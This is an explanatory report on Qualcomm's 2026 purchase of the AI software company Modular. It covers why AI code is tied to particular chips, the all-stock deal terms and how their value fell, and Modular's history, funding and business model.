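# Qualcomm's 2026 acquisition of the AI software company Modular

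## What do Qualcomm and Modular make, and why is AI software tied to particular chips?

Qualcomm is an American company best known for its mobile phone chips. On June 24, 2026, it agreed to buy Modular, whose software lets developers run AI models on different makers' chips without rewriting the code for each. The deal closed on July 28. Qualcomm (2026) announced the completion a day later and said that Modular's products would continue under their own names.

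### The two companies

Qualcomm earns its money from chips and patents. Its chip business, QCT, supplies integrated circuits and system software for phones, cars and the consumer, industrial and networking devices that the company calls IoT (internet of things), according to Qualcomm's *Segment Information*. Its licensing business, QTL, charges other firms to use Qualcomm's patents, and makers of certain wireless products cannot avoid using some of them. Qualcomm owns no plants that make silicon wafers for these chips and, apart from some radio parts, pays suppliers to manufacture, assemble and test the circuits it designs.

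Phones still bring in most of Qualcomm's revenue. In the fiscal year that ended on September 27, 2026, the company took in $43.1 billion, including $37.2 billion from chips and $5.6 billion from licensing, according to 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026). Phone chip revenue fell 13% from the previous year to $24.1 billion, about 65% of chip sales. Car chip revenue grew 52% to $6.0 billion, and IoT revenue grew 8% to $7.1 billion. The breakdown does not list data-center chips separately.

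Modular makes software, not chips. It has three products: Mojo, a programming language; MAX, which compiles AI models and serves them to users; and Modular Cloud, for running AI on many machines at once. Together they support hardware from six makers, as 안 (2026), in *[스냅드래곤 서밋 2026] 퀄컴, 모듈러로 AI SW 통합…스냅드래곤까지 확대* reported from a Qualcomm event in September. The software sits between AI models and chips. Modular says customers need not adopt all of it, because it also plugs into tools they already have. In *Qualcomm acquires AI software company Modular* (2026), the trade outlet Evertiq judged that Qualcomm was strong in chips but lacked this kind of software.

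### From a model down to a chip

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for combining them with an input through dozens of stages of arithmetic, such as multiplying matrices and adding vectors. Training sets the parameters, and inference means running the trained model to produce answers. A chatbot typically runs through all the stages once for each word or piece of a word it produces, so one reply can take hundreds of passes.

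Any computer can do this arithmetic on its CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs. But the arithmetic is simple and repetitive, and much of it can be done at the same time, so it suits an accelerator, a chip built to do AI arithmetic quickly. The most common accelerator is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which began as a chip for drawing images and has thousands of small arithmetic units. Phones and laptops often contain an NPU (neural processing unit), an accelerator that uses little power. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip designed for one kind of work or one customer, such as the TPU, which Google developed for AI.

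Inference also happens in many places, from data centers to phones, cars and factory machines. Computing on or near the user's device is called "edge" computing. At Qualcomm's investor day on June 24, chief executive Cristiano Amon said the company's products ranged in power from under 2 milliwatts to about 200 kilowatts (Qualcomm, 2026). The upper figure is about 100 million times the lower one, a range no single chip design could cover.

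People who build models rarely write instructions for a chip. They write in a framework, a library of ready-made operations. The best known is PyTorch, which Meta released in 2016. The framework runs on top of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. These are unrelated to operating system kernels. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions for a particular chip. The driver, the lowest layer, passes data and work from the rest of the computer to the accelerator. According to *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 2* (Lattner, 2025), modern frameworks contain thousands of kernels, each very difficult to write. Chris Lattner co-founded Modular and was running it at the time, and had earlier created widely used compiler software.

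Most models add lists of numbers many times, as one small step among others. To add two lists of 1,000 numbers in PyTorch, a developer writes little more than `c = a + b`. PyTorch checks which device holds the lists and picks the addition kernel for that device.

The kernel describes the work of one thread, and the GPU runs many threads in parallel. Threads come in blocks. Lattner's sample code puts 256 threads in each block, so thread t in block b handles position 256b + t in the lists. A thousand numbers need four blocks, or 1,024 threads, so the kernel first checks whether the position is within the list. The last 24 threads fail this check and do nothing.

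A compiler has to translate that kernel before it can run. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes this step for the same operation. Nvidia's compiler first separates the code meant for the CPU from the code meant for the GPU. It then turns the GPU code into PTX, a list of basic instructions for a processor that does not physically exist, and turns the PTX into binary code for one real type of GPU. Most of the PTX for this kernel works out which position a thread should handle and where in memory to find it. The addition itself takes four instructions: load a number from the first list, load one from the second, add them, and store the result.

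When the program runs, the driver reserves memory on the GPU, copies the two lists there, starts the kernel and copies the answer back. In a real model the data usually stays on the GPU between operations, because copying is slow. Even on the GPU, moving the data in this example takes longer than adding it. Each number occupies four bytes, so a thread moves twelve bytes to do one addition, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Much of the skill in writing kernels is in keeping those units busy, and how to do that depends on the chip.

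### Why code for one chip fails on another

The most basic obstacle is the instruction set, the list of instructions that a processor can execute and the binary codes for them. Chipmakers use different instruction sets, and a binary built for one will not run on another. Even Nvidia's own instruction sets differ between generations, and sometimes between products of the same generation. Nvidia gives each GPU a version number that identifies its features. Under the rule in Nvidia's *The CUDA platform*, a binary built for version 8.6 will load on a GPU of version 8.9 but not on one of version 8.0 or 9.0.

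Nvidia reduces this problem by letting developers ship PTX along with the binaries. If no binary matches the GPU, the driver translates the PTX on the user's machine, so a program compiled for a 2018 GPU generation can run on one from 2025. But Nvidia's tools translate PTX only for Nvidia's GPUs, not for an AMD GPU or a Qualcomm NPU.

Even if a compiler could produce valid instructions for every chip, memory would still cause trouble. Most of the arithmetic in a language model, for example, is matrix multiplication. The simplest way to multiply two n-by-n matrices fetches about 2n³ numbers from main memory, because each of the n² results needs a whole row and a whole column. Programmers reduce this by copying T-by-T tiles of the matrices into a small, fast memory on the chip and using each number T times before discarding it. This cuts the number of fetches to about 2n³/T, so larger tiles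 are better as long as they fit in the fast memory.

With two-byte numbers, a pair of T-by-T tiles takes up 4T² bytes, so 128-by-128 tiles fill 64 kilobytes and 256-by-256 tiles fill 256 kilobytes. If two chips have exactly those amounts of fast memory, a kernel written for the smaller chip gives correct answers on the larger one but fetches twice as much data as it needs to. The larger chip's kernel cannot run on the smaller one until somebody changes the tile size.

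Real accelerators differ in the type and placement of their memory, as well as the amount. Tony Pialis, who heads Qualcomm's data-center business, described several designs at the investor day. The usual GPU exchanges data with stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Other makers have announced accelerators that rely on SRAM, which is very fast but holds little. Qualcomm's next accelerator, due in 2027, puts the processor directly underneath a stack of memory. Pialis was promoting that design, but the differences in layout are real, and a kernel that times its data movements for one layout will probably time them badly for another.

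Chips also differ in the number formats they handle. A parameter can be stored in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, with some loss of precision at each step down. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on a phone. Each chip has circuits for only some formats. For the others, the software has to convert the numbers first, which takes time and can undo part of the saving. Moving a model from a data-center GPU to a phone's NPU may mean rounding its parameters to a format the NPU handles well, then checking that the model still gives good answers.

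### Running, and running fast

Code has hardware portability if it runs on different makers' chips without being rewritten, and performance portability if it also runs fast on each of them. The kernel with the small tiles has only hardware portability.

Even among Nvidia's own GPUs, code that runs on a new chip may not run fast. PTX keeps old programs running on new GPUs, but it does not redesign their kernels. Lattner writes that most kernels made for one generation still work on the next, but often far below the speed the new chip could reach, so engineers face large rewrites with each generation. Lattner had reason to stress this because he was selling an alternative, but his claim is consistent with the arithmetic of tiles. If code falls short of a new chip's potential when it moves between generations of one maker's GPUs, there is little reason to expect a smaller shortfall when it moves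 to another maker's chips.

The lost speed makes inference more expensive. A company whose kernels run at half the possible speed needs about twice as many chips to serve the same users, and much more electricity. When it announced the deal in June, Qualcomm (2026) argued that performance per watt, the amount of computation a chip does for each unit of electrical power, drives the cost of inference. Slow portable code may be good enough for trying out a model, but it is poorly suited to a service with millions of users.

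### CUDA and lock-in

Most discussion of this problem focuses on CUDA, which Nvidia launched in 2006. Nvidia's *CUDA Programming Guide* defines it as "a parallel computing platform and programming model". People often use the name for the programming language alone, a form of C++ with additions for GPUs, but the platform also includes the compiler, the driver (which Nvidia likens to an operating system for the GPU) and a large set of libraries. These include cuDNN, which dates from 2014 and supplies tuned kernels for deep learning, and cuBLAS, which supplies tuned kernels for linear algebra. The platform also has finished, higher-level products such as TensorRT-LLM, for serving language models.

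Developers who use the libraries leave the speed problem to Nvidia's engineers. According to Lattner, Nvidia rewrites the libraries for every generation of its hardware and keeps the source code closed. A developer who calls a library function gets a fast kernel on the newest GPU without knowing how the kernel works, but only if Nvidia made the GPU.

That condition leads to lock-in, where changing suppliers is so hard that a customer stays even when a rival's product is cheaper or better. How hard it is depends on the layer at which a team works. Developers who write only in PyTorch may need to change very little, as long as the new chip's maker has supplied a good kernel for every operation in their model. Those who wrote their own CUDA kernels have to rewrite, retune and test them again. A team that serves its models through TensorRT-LLM depends on a product made for Nvidia's GPUs, even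 if it has never worked on a kernel. *CUDA is the incumbent, but is it any good?* (Lattner, 2025) lists "deep platform dependence" among the drawbacks even for engineers who merely build on top of CUDA.

Lock-in only partly explains CUDA's position. In *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, Lattner (2025) also credits good execution, long investment, continuity and some luck. Alternatives exist, including AMD's ROCm and Intel's oneAPI. But each chip maker's new platform gives developers another set of tools to learn and is an enormous job for the maker to build. 안 reports that Lattner said at the September event that every hardware team had had to build its own software from scratch. If a framework needs a thousand kernels and six makers each write their own, the industry must write and tune six thousand kernels, then rework many of them when new chips arrive.

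Modular supplies a common software layer to replace that duplicated work. In its June announcement, Qualcomm said Modular's platform runs models on CPUs, GPUs, NPUs and custom ASICs with "industry-leading performance" and without a rewrite for each accelerator. Anyone with the chips can check whether the same code runs on all of them. Checking the performance claim requires comparing the platform with the best software available for each chip, and a good result on one GPU would be little evidence of good performance on an NPU in a phone.

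## What did the two companies agree, and what did Qualcomm pay?

Qualcomm paid for Modular almost entirely in new Qualcomm shares. It offered shares worth up to $3.92 billion when it announced the deal on June 24, 2026. The shares it issued were worth about $3.1 billion when the deal closed on July 28. Most of the difference came from a fall in Qualcomm's share price.

### From the leak to the closing

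News of the deal leaked on Monday, June 22. Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026) reported that Qualcomm was in advanced talks to buy Modular at a valuation of about $4 billion. Its unnamed sources said that an announcement could come within weeks and that the details could still change. Babu reported for Reuters the same day that a funding round had valued Modular at $1.6 billion nine months earlier.

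Qualcomm announced the deal two days after the leak, on the day of its investor meeting in New York. Its press release described the software and the strategy but gave no price. Rooprai and Varghese reported for Reuters that Qualcomm expected to issue up to 19.2 million shares to Modular's equity holders, and calculated the $3.92 billion from the last closing share price. According to Quartz (2026), the holders would get their shares in a private placement, meaning that Qualcomm would issue them to a limited group without first registering them for public sale.

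WIRED's article *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* reported that both founders and about 150 employees were expected to join Qualcomm. Modular would stay a standalone entity "for the foreseeable future", with its headquarters in Los Altos, California, though it is unclear how much independence that implies. When the deal closed, Qualcomm appointed Modular's chief executive, Chris Lattner, executive vice president for advanced AI software and platforms. Cristiano Amon told analysts on July 29 that integration was under way, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

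In June, Qualcomm expected to close the deal in the second half of 2026, subject to customary conditions and "applicable regulatory approvals". The deal closed four weeks into that period, 34 days after the announcement. Qualcomm named no regulator in either press release. Paul, Weiss, which advised Qualcomm, lists three antitrust partners on its team, but law firms routinely put antitrust lawyers on deals of this size, so this is weak evidence of any particular review.

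The law most likely to have delayed closing was the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to report most large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. No review delayed the deal for long. Qualcomm and Modular could have closed when they did if they filed within a few days of the announcement and the wait ended without an in-depth investigation, but this is only an inference from the dates.

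### Why $3.92 billion became $3.1 billion

In an all-stock deal with a set number of shares, the value of the payment moves with the buyer's share price until closing. Someone entitled to 1% of the payment for Modular could expect up to 192,000 Qualcomm shares, worth about $39 million at the announcement and about $33 million by the closing date.

Some companies protect a deal's value by agreeing that the buyer will issue more shares if its share price falls. Qualcomm and Modular evidently had no such arrangement, or at most a partial one. Keeping the value at $3.92 billion would have taken nearly 23 million shares, but Qualcomm issued about 18 million.

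Qualcomm filed its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the day after the deal closed. The report values Modular at approximately $3.1 billion, based on Qualcomm's closing share price on July 28, and describes the payment as "primarily" the 18 million shares. Dividing the value by the number of shares gives a price of about $172 per share. The true price may differ by a few dollars because both numbers are rounded and a small part of the payment took some other form.

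| | Announcement, June 24 | Completion, July 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm shares | up to 19.2 million | about 18 million |
| Price per share | about $204 | about $172 (implied) |
| Total value | $3.92 billion | about $3.1 billion |

The value of the shares fell by about $820 million, or 21%. Qualcomm issued 1.2 million fewer shares, which at $204 each accounts for about $245 million of the fall. The $32 drop in the share price, on the remaining 18 million shares, accounts for about $575 million, or about 70% of it. These proportions vary slightly with rounding and with which change one counts first, but the share price explains at least about two-thirds of the fall either way.

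Qualcomm did not explain the lower share count. The 19.2 million shares were a maximum, and the final number in such deals often depends on the seller's cash, debts and unvested employee stock at closing. If Qualcomm held back some shares to give to employees later, part of the reduction is only a delay in issuing them.

Qualcomm's existing shareholders gave up a share of their company in the deal. Qualcomm had 1,050 million shares outstanding on July 27, the day before closing, so 18 million new ones increased the total by 1.7%. A shareholder who owned 1% of Qualcomm before the deal owned about 0.983% afterwards. The full 19.2 million would have increased the total by 1.8%. Neither percentage depends on the share price, so it would be misleading to say that Qualcomm got a discount of $820 million.

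Qualcomm's share price mattered when the two sides were settling how many shares to exchange, and it had risen steeply that spring. In its regular stock buybacks, the company paid an average of $130 a share between March 30 and April 26, and $222 between May 25 and June 28. At $130 a share, a payment of $3.92 billion would have taken about 30 million shares.

Qualcomm repurchased 42 million shares in the nine months to June 28, more than twice as many as it issued for Modular. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists 1,070 million shares outstanding on November 2. That is close to the July total plus the Modular shares, so later buybacks had not offset the dilution by then.

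Paying in shares also let Qualcomm keep its cash. The company held about $8.3 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, and a cash payment of $3.92 billion would have used almost half of that.

### Shares for executives and money for employees

Of the 18 million shares, Qualcomm issued 4 million, worth about $700 million and more than a fifth of the payment, to "certain executives" on condition that they work for the company for four years. In its quarterly report, Qualcomm does not name the executives or say whether they earn the shares in yearly steps or all at the end.

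If a seller must continue working to keep a payment, accountants may treat some of it as wages for future work. Qualcomm says it will record part of the $700 million as compensation expense and the rest as purchase price, but in July it did not say how much would go to each. The purchase price in its accounts will therefore be less than $3.1 billion but at least about $2.4 billion.

Qualcomm's purchase of the connectivity company Alphawave in December 2025 gives a rough idea of the split between purchase price and pay. Qualcomm gave Alphawave's executives shares worth $746 million. It counted $453 million of that as purchase price and the other $293 million, or 39%, as pay for four years of service. If the proportion were the same for Modular, about $275 million would count as pay, or roughly $70 million a year, and the purchase price would be about $2.8 billion. The actual split could be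 quite different, since it depends on the terms of each executive's shares.

WIRED also reported $300 million for Modular's employees, which Qualcomm does not mention in its quarterly report. According to the article, the deal "includes" this money, so it is not in addition to the headline price. The simplest explanation is that the executives' shares and the employees' money are separate. WIRED counts the two founders separately from the roughly 150 employees, who would receive an average of $2 million each.

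The share counts fit this explanation. A later filing, discussed below, lists 17.8 million shares that Modular's holders could resell, 1.4 million fewer than the ceiling of 19.2 million. At the June price, 1.4 million shares were worth $286 million. Qualcomm could have set aside about that many to give to employees as they complete further service. Those shares would not be among the ones issued at closing.

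WIRED's $300 million could instead be the part of the executives' package that Qualcomm planned to treat as pay. The executives' 4 million shares were worth about $816 million at the June price, and 39% of that, the proportion that counted as pay at Alphawave, is about $320 million. This explanation seems less likely, because describing a payment to a few executives as money for employees would be odd, but the published figures do not rule it out.

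### Resale, accounts and running costs

People who receive shares in a private placement must wait before they can freely sell them on the stock market, unless the company registers the shares for resale with the SEC. Newsquawk's *Qualcomm (QCOM) selling stockholders may resell up to 17.8mln shares* reported a filing that registers the shares from the Modular deal. Such filings are routine. For example, Qualcomm's *Prospectus* (2021) covered the resale of up to 1,177,635 shares that it had issued or would issue for NuVia, a chip design company.

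The registration allows the holders to sell their shares but does not require them to, and it creates no new shares. Any money from the sales goes to the holders, not to Qualcomm. Since 17.8 million rounds to the 18 million in the quarterly report, the registration probably includes the executives' shares, which would still be subject to the four-year condition. The other 14 million or so could be sold sooner, but they make up only about 1.3% of Qualcomm's stock.

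A buyer also has to divide the purchase price among the things it bought, such as technology and customer contracts. The remainder is goodwill, which covers assets that accountants do not list separately, including a skilled workforce. Qualcomm said in July that it was too soon after closing to give even a preliminary division for Modular. Under accounting rules, it has until late July 2027, a year after closing, to finalize the figures. The division will show how much of the price Qualcomm assigns to existing software rather than to the team and the business it hopes to build. It will also affect later profits, because companies write off acquired technology over several years but keep goodwill on the books unless it loses value.

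The acquisition's effect on Qualcomm's operating expenses is hard to isolate. On the July 29 call, finance chief Akash Palkhiwala forecast operating expenses of about $2.7 billion for the following quarter. He said the figure reflected both the Modular purchase and spending on future data-center products, but did not say how much came from each.

Modular probably accounts for a small part of the $2.7 billion in quarterly costs that Qualcomm forecasts. If each of its 150 or so employees cost $500,000 a year in salary and overheads, an illustrative figure, they would add about $19 million a quarter, or 0.7% of the total. Computing costs would be extra. The forecast is also "non-GAAP", so it leaves out some costs that standard accounting includes, such as pay in shares. Most of what Qualcomm spends to keep Modular's executives will therefore not appear in the $2.7 billion, although it will reduce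 Qualcomm's net income under standard accounting.

### The share price in the week of the announcement

Qualcomm's stock moved sharply three times around the announcement, though not necessarily because of what investors thought of Modular. It first fell nearly 2% on June 22, the day of the leak, and another 0.5% after hours, according to Asianet Newsable. On June 23 it closed 8% lower, as finanzen.at's *QUALCOMM Aktie* reported.

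Qualcomm's share price fell from about $222 to $204 on June 23, which cut its market value by nearly $19 billion, almost five times the price of Modular. Investors often sell a company's shares when they hear that it plans a large purchase, especially one paid for in stock, but that alone isn't a convincing explanation for a fall this large. Even if investors had thought Modular was worthless, issuing 19.2 million shares for it should have lowered the share price by less than 2%.

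Investors may also have been worried about other purchases. The Information, a technology news site, had reported the week before that Qualcomm was in talks to buy the AI chip company Tenstorrent for $8 billion to $10 billion. Yet the two deals together would have cost at most about $14 billion, less than the fall in Qualcomm's market value. A broader drop in chip stocks or nerves before the investor meeting could also have contributed. The cause remains unclear, even though the fall came a day after the leak.

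The 8% fall in Qualcomm's shares lowered the deal's headline price. SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (2026) says the $3.92 billion figure uses Qualcomm's last "unaffected" closing price, which normally means the price before news of a deal gets out. However, $3.92 billion divided by 19.2 million shares is about $204, which matches the close on June 23, after the leak and the fall. At the June 22 close, the same shares would have been worth $4.26 billion.

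Qualcomm's shares rose 1.5% to $207.25 on the morning of June 24, after it announced the deal but before the market opened. This is the closest measure of how investors reacted to the Modular deal alone, but it is a weak one. Few shares trade before the opening, the leak had already given investors most of the news, and some were probably buying ahead of the investor meeting.

In the third move, Qualcomm's shares jumped 14% after hours that evening. By then Qualcomm had presented two data-center chips and a supply contract with Meta, which would use one of them over several generations. It had also raised its target for revenue outside phone chips to $40 billion in fiscal 2029 (Qualcomm, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company now forecast adjusted earnings of $18 a share, against the $15.26 analysts had expected.

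That earnings forecast was 18% above what analysts expected, which could by itself explain a jump of this size. The jump added roughly $30 billion to Qualcomm's market value, more than seven times what it had offered for Modular. The Modular deal may also have contributed, since investors who thought Qualcomm's new chips needed better software had more reason to believe the targets once it had agreed to buy Modular. But no one can separate that effect from those of the chips, the contract and the forecast, which investors learned about on the same day.

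Qualcomm's stock had lost the gain by the time Modular's holders received their shares. It traded at about $172 on July 28, 16% below its close on June 23, the day before the deal was announced.

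## How did Modular get from its founding in 2022 to a sale?

Modular was about four and a half years old when its founders, employees and investors received their Qualcomm shares. It had raised $380 million and spent most of its first three years on research. As recently as 2025, its chief executive, Chris Lattner, had argued that hardware companies were badly placed to do Modular's work.

### Two founders from Google

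Lattner had spent most of his career on compilers. As a graduate student at the University of Illinois, he started LLVM, an open-source set of compiler parts that language designers and chip makers can share. He joined Apple straight after his doctorate and created the programming language Swift there. In *Chris Lattner, Modular*, an interview with Modular investor DFJ Growth, he said he worked on Swift at weekends for a year and a half before showing it to his manager. Apple launched Swift in 2014.

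Lattner then briefly ran the software team for Tesla's Autopilot. He told DFJ Growth that he learned a great deal about AI there but did not want to work at Tesla. He moved to Google in August 2017, according to the doc.surf encyclopedia entry *Chris Lattner*. There he worked on the software for Google's TPU chips and on TensorFlow, Google's framework for building AI models. He also co-founded MLIR, an open-source framework for building compilers that translate code through several levels of detail.

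Tim Davis was a product manager at Google. GV's *Modular and Qualcomm*, an account by Modular's first lead investor, credits him with founding TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. Google's managers sent Davis to help Lattner, who told DFJ Growth that he didn't welcome the help at first. Davis kept pressing him to connect the technology to what customers wanted.

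Lattner left Google in January 2020 to run engineering at SiFive, which designs processors based on the open RISC-V instruction set, while Davis stayed at Google. They started planning a company in late 2021 and founded Modular in 2022, though they are often described in short histories of Modular as having left Google together to start it.

The two founders chose a problem they had faced at Google. HotHardware's *Qualcomm Acquires AI Startup Modular To Challenge NVIDIA's Dominance* reports that fragmented AI infrastructure had frustrated them both there. Lattner described the plan to DFJ Growth as a more open way to develop AI software that didn't depend on the underlying hardware.

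### $380 million in three rounds

GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, had been interested in Lattner since one of its investors sent him a cold email in 2018. It led Modular's first round and brought in Greylock, SV Angel and others. That round raised $30 million in June 2022, according to Sacra's *Modular*, a profile of the company's finances. The second round, in August 2023, raised $100 million at a valuation of about $600 million. Clark and Holmes's *Modular, AI Startup Challenging Nvidia, Discusses Funding at $600 Million Valuation* gives the same valuation in its headline. Deep Nishar led the second round, according to GV.

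Modular (2025) announced the third and last funding round on September 24, 2025. The round raised $250 million and valued Modular at $1.6 billion, which the company described as almost triple the previous valuation. Thomas Tull's US Innovative Technology fund led the round, DFJ Growth joined, and all existing investors took part.

| Date | Event | Money raised | Value of Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
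| June 2022 | First round | $30 million | not known |
| August 2023 | Second round | $100 million | about $600 million |
| September 2025 | Third round | $250 million | $1.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Qualcomm's offer | | up to $3.92 billion |
| July 2026 | Sale closes | | about $3.1 billion |

ABI Research (2026), a market research firm, puts the 2025 valuation at $1.9 billion, but Modular's own figure is more likely to be right. The higher figure may come from adding the $250 million to a valuation that already included it, which would give $1.85 billion.

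Qualcomm's offer was 2.45 times Modular's September 2025 valuation. By the time the deal closed, ten months after the funding round, the price had fallen to about 1.9 times that valuation, so the common description of it as more than double the last valuation is true only of the announced price.

The third-round investors made a profit at either price. Their $250 million bought about 15.6% of the company. If Modular issued no further shares and everyone was paid in proportion to their holdings, that stake was worth about $610 million at the announcement and $480 million at the closing. The closing figure assumes that the 4 million shares Qualcomm issued to executives replaced equity they already owned. If the executives received those shares on top of their equity, the other holders divided only about $2.4 billion, and the stake was worth about $375 million, still a gain of 50% in ten months.

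### From a private project to open source

Modular worked in private until May 2, 2023, when it presented the Mojo programming language and an engine for running AI models, according to *Chris Lattner*, the career page on Lattner's website. In March 2024, Lattner gave a talk at Nvidia's GTC conference on Mojo and MAX, Modular's model-serving software.

Research still took up most of the company's time. Lattner looked back on about three years of it in a June 2025 podcast interview, according to a machine-generated summary by Summify. Modular aimed to match the best performance on Nvidia's chips without using CUDA, and Lattner wanted to be satisfied with the result before releasing it widely.

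Modular's releases came faster in 2025. In May, the company open-sourced more than 450,000 lines of kernel code. In June, it introduced Mammoth, a tool for serving models across many machines, and extended its whole platform to AMD's GPUs. By September, the open code had passed 600,000 lines and the company was adding support for Apple's GPUs.

Modular kept Mojo's compiler closed throughout this period. Developers could read and change the kernels and Mojo's standard library, but they depended on Modular's compiler to build them. Lattner told DFJ Growth that Modular was holding back the core compiler for technical and business reasons.

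On February 10, 2026, Modular also bought BentoML, whose open-source software packages AI models and runs them as services. Lattner, Yang and Davis (2026) gave no price in *BentoML Joins Modular* but said that more than 10,000 organizations used the software, including over 50 of the Fortune 500. (Chaoyu Yang was BentoML's chief executive.) Modular already had a language, a compiler and a serving engine, and BentoML added the tools for operating models day to day. The two companies had spent months working together for customers before the deal.

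That spring Modular was running models for customers on Modular Cloud, its hosted service. It offered Google's open model Gemma 4, and in June it added M3 on the day the Chinese company MiniMax released it. Modular opened the service to everyone in August.

Modular made several of its largest releases in the three months after the sale closed. It released Mojo 1.0 on August 11 and published the compiler's source code a week later under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any use. On October 22 it published the source of MAX under its own license, which permits free commercial use. NAND Research's *ModCon 2026*, an analyst's note on Modular's August conference, lists Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and two families of Qualcomm accelerators among the hardware Modular then supported. Modular already supported chips from Nvidia, AMD and Apple.

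Modular had committed to opening Mojo in the second half of 2026 before anyone announced the deal, ABI Research notes, though Peddie (2026), in *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA*, wrote that Qualcomm had given away a compiler it paid billions to own. Modular probably also started adding support for Qualcomm's accelerators before the deal closed, since it showed that support working only three weeks afterwards, and adding a new type of chip usually takes longer. If so, the two companies did at least part of this work together as separate firms, though it is unclear when they started.

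### Free software, paid services

Modular gave away its core software and charged for help using it at scale. In the June 2025 interview, according to Summify, Lattner described revenue from managing clusters of machines for large companies and from support. By late 2026, customers could run MAX on their own machines, use models that Modular hosted on its cloud, or have Modular's software and engineers work inside their own cloud. The third option included custom kernels written by Modular's staff.

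The MAX license gave Modular another way to charge. Until August 2026, it restricted the devices people could run the software on, and large users who needed more than it allowed would presumably have had to negotiate. Modular dropped the restriction after the sale, which suggests that license fees mattered less once a chip maker owned the software, but it has not said how much those fees brought in.

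Modular did not publish its revenue either. When it announced the $250 million round, it reported tens of thousands of downloads a month, growing by 75% each month, and trillions of tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) served every day. These figures show interest in the software but are weak evidence of income, partly because most people who download free software never pay for it. The growth rate cannot have lasted long, since a year of 75% monthly growth would multiply monthly downloads by more than 800.

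The customer list has a similar weakness, because it doesn't separate companies that paid Modular from those that cooperated for other reasons. In the same announcement, Modular applied the term "co-architects" to the AI companies Inworld and SF Compute, the trading firm Jane Street, the cloud providers Oracle, AWS, Lambda Labs and TensorWave, and the chip makers AMD and Nvidia. GV, which was selling its stake when it wrote about Modular, mentions hedge funds, large cloud companies and chip makers among the users but names none.

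At least one of the named firms, Jane Street, used the technology. Ron Minsky of Jane Street described the firm's early experience with Mojo when he interviewed Lattner in September 2025. It is less clear whether Hippocratic AI, whose software talks with patients, used it. Modular announced a partnership with the company in May 2026, but the same announcement described a production system running on several frameworks, including SGLang and vLLM, two open-source rivals of MAX. Hippocratic AI was still evaluating newer frameworks.

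Without public revenue figures, outsiders cannot calculate how many years of Modular's sales Qualcomm's price represented. The valuations reflect what investors, and later Qualcomm, expected the software to be worth, and little public information about the business exists to check them against.

### Partners who were also competitors

WIRED's *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* described Modular as being in a "tricky position" because it competed with software its partners had developed in-house, such as Nvidia's CUDA and AMD's ROCm. Those partners included the big chip makers, large cloud companies such as Amazon, and even Apple.

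In the months before the sale, Lattner presented Modular's software at events held by both Nvidia and AMD. In March 2026 he returned to Nvidia's GTC conference, which the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opened by celebrating CUDA's twentieth anniversary. Hours later, Lattner was on the exhibition floor explaining to an audience how Modular would loosen Nvidia's hold on developers (Heath, 2026, *Trying to break Nvidia's lock-in*). On April 30, eight weeks before the Qualcomm announcement, he spoke at AMD's developer event about running an image model on AMD's hardware with Modular's software.

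AMD had a reason to welcome him, since software that frees customers from CUDA helps AMD sell chips. But the same software lets those customers leave AMD just as easily, and if it became the standard, AMD would depend on a small outside company for a software layer that Nvidia controls itself. Nvidia had less to gain, but software that runs well on its chips helps it sell more of them, and refusing to work with Modular would not have stopped Modular from supporting Nvidia's GPUs.

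Modular Cloud gave Modular a second group of competitors. ABI Research compares Modular with Fireworks AI, Baseten and Modal, which run models for customers mainly on Nvidia's GPUs. The cloud providers that Modular counted as partners also sell computing. To win cloud customers, Modular had to spend money on hardware as well as engineers, and compete on price with companies that bought far more hardware.

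### The case for independence and the decision to sell

One of the two reasons Lattner gave for building Modular as a startup was practical. He told DFJ Growth that Modular needed engineers from companies such as Apple, Google and Meta, that hiring them took a great deal of capital, and that only a venture-backed company could do it. He did not think it could be done inside a division of Google's parent company such as YouTube or Waymo.

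The other reason was incentives. On Modular's blog in April 2025, Lattner asked why hardware companies had failed to produce a good alternative to CUDA despite having brilliant engineers and so much to gain. He blamed misaligned incentives, conflicting priorities and a habit of underestimating how much they needed to invest in software. He also told WIRED in 2025 that the problem was "structural" and had to be solved outside a large technology company. That September he told Signals and Threads, Jane Street's podcast, that somebody had to do this work to get an ecosystem where "one vendor doesn't control everything".

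The sale to Qualcomm fits the practical reason, since a company of Qualcomm's size can pay for engineers. It is harder to reconcile with the argument about incentives, because Qualcomm has its own chips to sell.

The founders said they sold Modular to gain scale. In the June announcement, Lattner said that joining Qualcomm would give Modular "the scale and platform reach" to speed up its mission, and he mentioned scale again when the deal closed. In posts that *Qualcomm Acquiring Modular* (2026) quotes, he added that Qualcomm's plans ranged from small devices to data centers and that the deal would begin "a new era in open software development for Qualcomm". He did not explain in either press release why the incentives he had described in 2025 would not apply to Modular's new owner.

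One possible answer is that Lattner expected rival companies to cooperate on Mojo as they had on his earlier project, LLVM. LLVM was developed largely inside Apple, yet Google adopted it and became a major contributor, and Nvidia uses it in CUDA. Lattner told DFJ Growth that he was most proud of having engineers from rival companies agree on one technically excellent project despite corporate politics. But LLVM was open source from early on, so no single company could take it away from the others, whereas Modular's compiler was still closed when he agreed to sell.

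Any other motives have to be inferred. Modular probably did not sell because it was running out of money. It had raised $250 million nine months earlier, enough to pay its roughly 150 employees for more than three years, assuming for illustration that each cost $500,000 a year. Renting GPUs for a cloud service could have used up the money much sooner, but Modular's spending on them is unknown.

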